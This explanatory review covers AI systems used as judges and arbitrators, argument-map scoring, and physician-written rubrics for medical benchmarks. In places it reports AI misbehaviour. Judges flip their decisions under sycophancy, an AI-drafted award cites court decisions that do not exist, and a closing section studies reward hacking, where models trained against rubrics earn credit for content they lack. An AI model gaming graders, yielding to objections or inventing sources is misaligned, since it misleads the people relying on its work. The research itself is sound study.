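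Suttle and Lillis wanted cases on which competent lawyers disagree, so they used appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They drew five at random from a collection of US federal appeals and took the most recent five each from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates because early trials suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, using only the facts and the legal question. It then wrote five more for each side with a summary of what the real lawyers had argued, which brought the total to 1,200 arguments across the four models. GPT-5.1 was the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

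For each trial, the researchers randomly picked a case and one argument for each side, always by different advocates. They put the arguments in random order and sent the same prompt to all 20 judges, each of which had to name the party that should win. The judges were large and small models, many of them tested with both more and less reasoning. Together they made about 24,000 decisions.

Because each advocate was randomly assigned a side, each would win about half the time before a judge that ignored advocacy. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as the distance of an advocate's win rate from half. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, for example, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5. The judge's overall score is the average over the six pairs of advocates.

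Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, meaning that the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The lowest scores are slightly inflated because chance alone rarely produces an exact tie. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would still average about 0.04.

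The table shows results for five of the judges. The first column of figures gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pair, when the advocates worked from the facts alone. For the second, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. For the third, they asked the judge to decide without any arguments, and then gave it only an argument for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two tests.

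| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins | Decision changes when order is swapped | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano seems to have had trouble telling a strong argument from a weak one. Swapping the order changed its decision 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Both advocates therefore won fairly often, which makes it look like the most independent judge in the table by the first measure. But when it heard only one side, it usually gave in. The three large models at the top rarely did, which suggests that they had formed views of their own. DeepSeek could tell the arguments apart and followed the stronger one nearly every time.

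Order affected every judge to some extent, and eight of the 20 significantly favoured either the first or the second party. Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time when given no arguments, so this variation probably doesn't explain all of its 18% reversal rate. However, two good arguments could make a case closer and the answer less stable.

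The form of a challenge also made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the opposing argument as a reply to its own earlier decision, it changed sides in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it saw the argument alone. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with their users. Showing the parties an AI system's draft award would help them find mistakes in it, but a system like this might abandon a sound draft because someone objected, so the objections would have to go to the human arbitrator.

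AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case. According to Quinn Emanuel, it works from a single party's submission. The judges in the last column also heard only one side.

### When the better advocate wins

Arguments are meant to be able to change the result of a hearing, so a decision that changes with the advocate is not necessarily a mistake. If these cases had agreed right answers, we could check whether good advocacy moved the AI judges towards them. But human appeal judges had already split on these cases, so either outcome has the support of some qualified judges. Suttle and Lillis accept that there is no correct amount of persuadability.

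What the judge responded to still matters. If GPT-5.1's argument included a precedent missing from GPT-4o's, the judge gained relevant information. If the two arguments had the same substance and GPT-5.1's was only better worded, GPT-4o's side lost because its lawyer was less fluent.

To separate the effect of content from that of presentation, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against itself before each of four judges. One version worked from the real lawyers' arguments and the other from the facts alone. The version with the lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the 68% result was statistically significant by itself. Content seems to affect the outcome, but Suttle and Lillis could not say how much.

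Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may be responding to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates agreed too rarely to be a reliable standard. The experiment also did not compare the AI judges with real judges, who may be swayed by a good advocate too.

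The number of separate points in an argument may be part of the explanation. The four Qwen judges favoured the advocate that made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could adjust the number of points to suit it.

The effect of order is easier to judge. Hart and Dworkin would disagree about whether these cases have right answers, but on either view the winner should not depend on whose argument comes first. An arbitrator can therefore check a draft decision without an answer key by running the case in both orders and looking harder at it if the winner changes. A change shows that the reasons in the draft did not settle the outcome, however well they read, though getting the same winner both times doesn't show that the decision is right. Suttle and Lillis also noticed judges occasionally naming a winner that their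 own reasoning seemed to reject.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Some legal disputes depend on the meaning of a single word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was later injured. American judges often give a word the meaning an ordinary speaker would give it. In a concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking AI models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" because he reasoned that they had learned from an enormous range of everyday writing.

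Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models answer such questions consistently. They asked each model about 138 short insurance disputes in nine ways, for a total of 1,242 questions per model. Some versions changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the contractor was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered or was not. The rest offered two lettered options in one order or the other. Someone with a settled view would answer all nine consistently, saying yes to "is he covered?" and no to "is he not covered?".

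The researchers put these questions to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4, and recorded the probability that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They found that slight changes in format could lead to "wildly different conclusions". A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could therefore try several wordings and show the court only the one that produced it.

The group compared the models' judgments with those of 1,338 American native English speakers, who had judged the same disputes and could answer yes, no or "can't decide". The two sets of judgments were at best moderately correlated, and some models matched people only under some of the wordings. Purushothama and colleagues also doubt Newsom's theory, because a model asked what a word means is probably drawing on what dictionaries and online discussions say about the word rather than on a survey of how people use it.

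These models are fairly old, and newer ones are probably more consistent, but argument order affected Suttle and Lillis's judges, which suggests that the problem remains.

### One reading or several

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the best way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. If 55 of them said that installing a trampoline is landscaping and 45 said it is not, the poll would show that people disagree about what the word means. If a chatbot instead answers "yes" and gives good reasons, the judge does not see that disagreement and may mistake an ambiguous contract for a clear one.

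Asking a chatbot about a case again may not show that the case is disputed. The 20 AI judges were given cases on which appeal judges had split. When they had to decide without being given any arguments, they gave their usual answer for the case between 71% and 97% of the time. Someone who put one of these cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times would probably get the same winner each time and could easily conclude that the law was settled.

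The harm could also spread beyond one case. When human arbitrators read the word "landscaping" differently, they issue conflicting awards, and lawyers learn from the conflict that the word needs a clearer definition. If the arbitrators all start from drafts by the same model, most of their awards may agree without anyone having had to defend their shared reading.

One reply is that the user asked the wrong question, because the yes-or-no format didn't allow an uncertain answer, whereas the human respondents could answer "can't decide." A judge could instead ask for every plausible reading and the best argument for each. Models can write such arguments, since all four advocates argued both sides of all 15 appeals. An arbitrator could also ask for two draft awards, one for the subcontractor and one for the owner, and compare them before choosing.

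That would improve on a single draft, but a capable model can argue for almost anything. Asked whether a car is a vehicle, it may offer two readings of that too. The judge then needs to know how much support each reading has, and the model's internal probabilities are not a reliable guide. Purushothama and colleagues found that neither the models' written answers nor their probabilities dependably matched human judgments.

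Researchers could run a rough test on published appeals. They could ask a model for all plausible readings in cases where the judges split, and count how often it includes the dissent's reading. They could then do the same with unanimous decisions, and count how often it offers a second reading that no judge took seriously. Some of those extra readings may be reasonable, because a unanimous case can still be hard.

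### Appeals and published reasons

In August 2025 a Montreal arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, decided a dispute between a clinic and a health authority. Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 because it relied on court decisions that an AI tool had made up, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). This was apparently the first time a court had set aside an AI-drafted award (Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*). The arbitrator's written reasons cited these decisions, so other people could look them up and find that they did not exist.

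The court's review was narrower than an appeal. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court held that an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, and set the award aside because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to an AI system. The court also said that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part in it. In this case, the invented sources formed the core of the reasoning (Taylor Wessing (2026)). Under the court's approach, an award that cited only real cases but badly misread the subcontractor's contract would probably survive. Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges to AAA's awards to concern issues such as disclosure and whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

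An ordinary appeal can correct an error of law, and it lets the losing party respond to the reasons for the decision. In AAA's process, the parties comment before the AI system has written any reasons, and by the time they read the award it is too late to contest those reasons. In an ordinary appeal, the subcontractor's lawyer could argue that the decision misread the phrase "in writing", the owner's lawyer could defend the decision, and judges who had no part in it would choose between the two arguments.

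Publication lets people outside the case compare decisions. An award that rejects a text message as a written order may look reasonable on its own, but a hundred published awards might show that text messages usually count when owners rely on them but not when subcontractors do, or that the party named first wins too often. Under AAA's confidentiality rule, only AAA can compare its awards this way.

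Courts that publish dissents also preserve the losing interpretation, which a later court can adopt. Because the courts had published both sides' opinions, Suttle and Lillis could find 15 cases on which judges had disagreed.

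## Argument maps that compute a verdict

An arbitrator can give five reasons for an award without making clear which ones the decision depended on. An argument map makes this easier to see by laying out the reasoning as a tree, with the conclusion at the top, reasons and objections below it, and further reasons and objections below those. Logic teachers used such diagrams in the nineteenth century. Computer scientists have since added numbers, so that a fixed formula can calculate from the arguments whether to accept the conclusion.

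In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), students draw maps in which each box holds one claim. A green bracket marked "because" links reasons to the claim they support, and a red bracket marked "however" links objections to the claim they oppose. Reasons or objections share a bracket if they work only together, and get separate brackets if each counts by itself. Boxes with dashed borders hold unstated assumptions.

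A map of the advice to the tenant with the broken boiler would group three claims under one green bracket: the home is unfit, the landlord has had written notice, and a reasonable time has passed. The tenant has the right to withhold rent only if all three are true. A dashed box below the second claim would hold the advice's unstated assumption that an email is written notice.

### From a diagram to a number

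The numerical version is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. Arguments can support or attack one another, and each has a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength before any responses are considered. A formula then adjusts each argument's score according to the arguments for and against it. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree, where arguments with no supporters or attackers keep their base scores, and works up to the claim at the top.

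In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues have a language model fill in the map. They prompt the model for one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. In a separate prompt, they ask it to rate how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and use the rating as that argument's base score. An ordinary program, not the model, then applies the formula and accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5, so the same map always produces the same verdict.

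The formula, DF-QuAD, dates from 2016. It first combines all the supporters of an argument. If their strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, the total support S is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, or 1 − ∏(1 − s) for short. Two supporters of strength 0.5 therefore give a total of 0.75. The total attack A combines the attackers in the same way. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is greater than A
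- b − b(A − S) if A is greater than S
- b if they are equal.

A net support of 0.2 therefore moves the score a fifth of the way to 1, and a net attack of 0.2 moves it a fifth of the way to 0.

In the construction dispute, a site manager had texted "go ahead", and the contract required changes to be ordered in writing. Suppose the claim that the text was a written order starts at a neutral 0.5. The supporting argument, with a score of 0.8, is that the text records the manager's instruction. The attacking argument, with a score of 0.6, is that builders normally take "in writing" to mean a signed form. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the program accepts it.

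The owner now attacks the supporting argument by pointing out that the text did not mention the drains, and gives this objection a strength of 0.5. The supporting argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Since the argument against the claim still has a strength of 0.6, the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, and the program rejects the claim.

### Corrections with a predictable effect

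Freedman and colleagues call a system contestable if people can dispute a step in its reasoning and reliably correct it. People can also argue with a chatbot, but the effect is hard to predict, partly because the model may give in out of sycophancy.

Two proven properties of DF-QuAD make this more precise. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if it contains an odd number. The owner's point about the drains is con because it attacks a supporter. A reply attacking that point would be pro. Raising the base score of a pro argument can never lower the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument can never increase it. The same holds for adding a new pro or con argument.

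A correction may still have no effect. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, the total support is 1, and adding more supporters doesn't change it. Freedman and colleagues point to another formula, quadratic energy, that satisfies a stricter version of both properties. But neither formula distinguishes a good correction from a bad one. An owner who thinks the point about the drains deserves 0.5 gets the same result as an owner who picks 0.5 to avoid paying.

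*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add supporters and attackers, or upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also type new information into a chat, which the application adds to the map as arguments. A map can have two layers below the claim, with up to four supporters and four attackers for the claim and for each argument in the upper layer. A user might therefore have 73 boxes to read, counting the claim, 8 arguments in the upper layer and 64 in the lower. Dejl and colleagues stopped at two layers to avoid overloading people, but they report no test with users.

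### How often the verdict is right

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims with known answers. They made the claims from three existing question sets covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning, and medical board exams. Each test used 500 claims, half of them true. They compared the maps with simpler methods, such as asking the model directly or using chain-of-thought.

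The table shows accuracy for maps with one supporter and one attacker. In one version, the model also gives the claim itself a base score. In the other, the claim starts at 0.5, so only the arguments affect the verdict.

| Claims and model | Asked directly | Chain-of-thought | Map, model scores the claim | Map, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
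| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

When the model scored the claim itself, the maps were about as accurate as the simpler methods. When the claim started at a neutral score instead, accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, though adding a second layer of arguments recovered 1 to 4 points. So a good part of the accuracy with model-scored claims seems to come from the model's initial score, which no argument in the map explains. That score can also be hard to overturn. If it is 0.9, total attack has to exceed total support by about 0.44 before the program rejects the claim.

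The neutral version is more transparent, but with only one supporting and one attacking argument, the verdict depends only on which one the model scored higher. The claim ends above 0.5 exactly when the supporter's score is higher than the attacker's. The formula only starts to affect the verdict when there are more arguments or more layers.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably write and score arguments better. They also answer direct questions better, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

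### Corrections that carry over to later cases

In these systems, a correction affects only the current claim, so someone who fixes a mistake about one text message has to fix it again in the next dispute. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that keeps corrections for later cases. A language model reads policy documents and builds a general argument map for each possible decision, giving each argument a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and scores the rest.

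The researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They built maps for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and invented 360 patients who differed in age, general condition, tumour location, a tumour marker and sex. Of these, only sex should not affect the treatment. An oncologist helped write and review rules that labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The best version of ArgEval matched 88% of these 3,240 labels, about the same as a model asked directly. Other versions did much worse, and one matched only 44%.

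The researchers then took a version that matched 80% of the labels and examined its advice for one older patient with a tumour in the thalamus. This version had ranked surgery and a high-dose course of radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted several of the map's scores for that radiotherapy course and clarified two descriptions the model used to extract facts relevant to surgery. Across all the patients, the share of matching labels rose to 88%, a gain of about 250 labels.

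This is a large gain from one case, but the patients differed in only a few ways, so one correction could apply to many of them. The researchers also chose the case and made the corrections themselves. A hospital using such a system would have to decide who may change a general map, because a mistaken correction would also affect later patients.

### Where the scores come from

Freedman and colleagues describe their maps as faithful explanations. This is true of the final calculation, since the verdict follows exactly from the arguments and their scores, but the maps don't show why the model gave one argument a score of 0.8 and another 0.6.

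The scores are also hard to interpret. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a related system for reviewing AI-written descriptions of data, and warns that its argument strengths are "not calibrated probabilities", so arguments with a strength of 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time. The AI agent that writes an argument also sets its base score. The choice of formula can matter as well as the choice of scores. Under this system's formula, an argument with no supporters or attackers always ends up between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score, while under DF-QuAD it would keep its base score.

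Freedman and colleagues expect people to disagree widely about how strong an argument is, so they judge the model's scores by whether the scores lead to correct verdicts, rather than by comparing them with human ratings. This works for exam questions, but not for contested questions, which have no agreed correct verdict.

Repeating an argument can distort the total, because DF-QuAD counts every argument separately. Suppose the model makes the point about signed forms twice in different words and gives it 0.6 each time. Total attack rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The claim's strength, which was 0.6 before the owner's objection, would have fallen to 0.48 with the repeated argument, and the program would have rejected the claim although nobody had made a new point. The original experiments avoided this by allowing only one supporter and one attacker for each argument, but the web application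 allows four of each.

A map can also leave out something important without any sign that it is missing. Suppose the site manager had approved earlier changes by text, but this is not in the map. After the owner's objection, the claim stands at 0.4. If the subcontractor adds the earlier approvals as a second supporter with a strength of 0.7, total support becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, the claim rises to 0.61 and the verdict changes again.

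### The case for an editable map

Supporters of these systems accept that the first map may be wrong. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model should propose arguments, a fixed program should evaluate them, and people should revise them using their values and knowledge of the situation. In their example, a system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition effectively. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the program recalculates, which may reverse the recommendation. The paper also calls for every argument to link to the passage it came from, so that people can spot unsupported claims.

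This is a good reply to the complaint about scores. A visible 0.8 is easier to challenge than a preference buried in prose. The owner and the subcontractor could each enter their own scores and see which of their disagreements change the verdict. If the verdict is the same with either score for signed forms, they can stop arguing about that score.

The case for these maps is less convincing when something is missing from them. A doctor may know about a contraindication that the model missed, but a tenant who has never heard that withheld rent must go into a separate account cannot add that rule to the map. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how easily people can find and correct mistakes in these maps. Inspecting and repairing a map may even take longer than working the problem out without one.

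### Do maps make people better at analysing arguments?

There is some evidence that learning to draw maps helps. Over several years, Cullen and colleagues taught a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback. Before and after the course, they and 56 students who had not taken it answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

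The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the other group answered 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a single course. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and after adjusting for this their advantage was about 1.5 questions. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know who wrote each essay marked 15 from the seminar and 44 from an introductory philosophy course. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

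The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, though they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place. A more serious problem is that the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. The seminar students might have improved as much by spending those hours on written outlines with the same feedback. Cullen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching.

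Later studies have not settled the matter. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualization in higher education, notes that few researchers have run large controlled experiments. For example, Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, found that students improved over four days of mapping, but their study had no comparison group.

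Checking an AI system's map requires reading a finished diagram, which is a different skill from drawing one. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, came closer to testing how people read such diagrams. They randomly assigned just under 100 master's students in Belgrade to rate the strength of short arguments from the text alone or from the text with a graph showing which arguments attacked which. They checked whether the ratings followed principles that researchers have proposed for formulas that score argument strength. One of these principles, anonymity, requires arguments in equivalent positions in the graph to have equal strength, whatever they are about. In one task with three such arguments, 24% of the students who saw only the text rated them equally, compared with 83% of those who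 also saw the graph.

The graph therefore brought people's judgments closer to the formula's, so it probably helps them follow how a map produces its verdict, but it may not help them notice a bad argument. A sound argument and a nonsensical one can occupy equivalent positions in the graph, and a reader who concentrates on the structure could miss the difference. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in maps and in prose versions.

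### Can a model find the weak point?

Another model might look for faults that people miss. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill, defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable on the available information but new information can overturn it. Each problem sets out premises, rules, conflicts and preferences between them, without base scores, and a program computes which claims stand. The 1,440 problems cover 12 tasks, such as identifying which claims stand, finding where the support for a failed claim breaks down, and adding something that overturns a conclusion.

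Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models and counted an answer as successful only if it met every requirement of the task. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%, and no other model solved more than 40%. The researchers did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, which may do better. Still, these results are a good reason to leave the final calculation to a program, as Freedman and colleagues do.

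Finding where an argument fails was one of the harder tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave a complete and correct diagnosis only 57.5% of the time, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. A user would usually learn most of what was wrong with an argument, but could not count on learning all of it.

Deveci and colleagues also used the program's verdicts to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The training improved the model's ability to bring about a requested result, such as making a claim stand or fall, much more than its ability to work out which claims should stand. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that requested a result, and from 16.4% to 26.6% on analysis and diagnosis.

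A program can mark the answers to ArgGYM's problems because they come with stated rules and preferences, and almost all of them use symbols instead of ordinary language. In the dispute over the text message, the owner and the subcontractor disagree about what the rule means and which argument is stronger, so a program would have no agreed answer to compare a model's diagnosis with.

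## Medical advice scored against physicians' criteria

Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a test. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes one of its cases, a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

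*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system has to request each finding from a separate language model that holds the case file, and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. The AI system MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The comparison may favor the system, because each physician worked alone and a hospital could bring in a team of specialists, though the researchers did know in advance which diagnosis counted as right.

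The study did not test the quality of treatment. That matters little for scurvy, which is treated with vitamin C. But two doctors who agree that a 75-year-old woman has high cholesterol may disagree about whether she should take a statin, and no blood test will show which of them gave good advice. To score an AI system's advice on such questions, researchers have asked physicians to write down what a good answer should contain.

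### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known test of this type is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations about health, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Some conversations came from AI models and others from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

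The model under test answers the last message in a conversation. Physicians have written a rubric for that conversation, with criteria such as which facts the answer should include or whether it avoids jargon. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Anyone who doubts a score can look up which criteria the answer missed and check the answer against them.

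OpenAI also published two smaller versions, HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus. The consensus version uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. In OpenAI's own tests of seven models from 2024 and 2025, scores on the full benchmark ranged from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3. On the hard version, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 scored 31.6%. On the consensus version, all seven scored between about 83% and 93%, so the criteria that physicians most agree on did little to separate these models.

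By June 2026, three GPT-5.6 models scored between 32.0 and 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. OpenAI now adjusts scores for answer length, so these can't be compared directly with o3's similar score. The adjustment lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers averaged 2,199 characters, from 34.3 to 32.7, and raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave shorter answers, from 31.4 to 32.0. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats between clinicians and AI systems and also penalizes long answers.

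### How often physicians agree

OpenAI had physicians grade some of the answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, each recording whether a physician thought an answer met a criterion. Nearly every answer had two graders per criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met overall. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

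Physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. Its macro-F1 score was 0.709. This score averages the F1 scores for criteria met and criteria not met, so a grader can't do well by marking every criterion as met. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports better agreement, though its cases and criteria differ from HealthBench's. Two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors, each made 82,500 matching decisions. The AI judge scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

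Very little of the disagreement between physicians comes from some grading more strictly than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders changed the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and disagreed about the ones in between.

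Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when a conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that test designers could reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

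The physicians were grading answers against criteria that someone else had already written, so their agreement on grades doesn't show that physicians agree about ambiguous cases. Two doctors can agree that an answer recommends a statin, and so meets a criterion, while disagreeing about whether it should have recommended one.

### Eighteen points without an ambulance

AI developers soon began to use rubrics to train models as well as test them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) links this change to the success of reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer and reward the model if it is right. No program can check medical advice this way, so developers use a rubric instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each answer against the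 criteria. The points become a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

A weighted sum lets minor items make up for a major omission. A man might write that his chest has been tight for half an hour and that the pain is spreading to his left arm. Suppose telling him to call emergency services is worth 10 points, and six other items are worth 3 points each: telling him to rest, telling him not to drive, naming a heart attack as a possible cause, asking about his medicines, listing risk factors, and explaining which tests a hospital will do. An answer that covers everything except the call scores 18 of the 28 points, while one that only tells him to call scores 10.

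The designer could instead group criteria that must be met together and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. For example, the criteria about calling, resting and not driving could form one group worth 16 points, and the other four criteria could form a second group worth 12.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Six minor items, no call | 18 | 12 |
| Call, rest and no driving | 16 | 16 |
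| Call only | 10 | 0 |

Grouping ranks the answer that includes the call and the two items grouped with it above the answer that omits the call. But an answer that only tells him to call an ambulance gets no points, though that may be the most useful sentence anyone could send him. The result also depends on how the designer divides the groups. If the first group contained only the call and the advice to rest, it would be worth 13 points and the other group 15, so the answer without the call would again score higher.

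### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a well-designed rubric needs a grader that applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, examined graders and rubrics separately. Reward hacking means that a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward should measure. This can happen when the grader credits criteria that an answer does not meet, or when the rubric leaves out something important, even if the grader applies it perfectly.

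To study the graders, the researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, changing only the grader. On medical answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%. At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria the model had newly gained credit for and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

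With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new medical credits that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, as the model increasingly learned to satisfy the grader rather than the criteria. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

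The two graders made similar mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongful credits, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some. In another 35%, the grader inferred something the answer did not state. In the rest, the grader accepted a related idea or the right general topic. In the chest-pain example, a grader that makes these mistakes might give the 10 points to an answer that calls chest pain "potentially serious" but never mentions an ambulance.

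Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly for the same problem and found it. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to see a doctor and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied one criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited that criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their awards. So both graders kept most of their awards even when the required content had been deleted. Some of those awards may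 be legitimate, if GPT-5.5 left traces of the content behind, but that seems unlikely to explain most of them.

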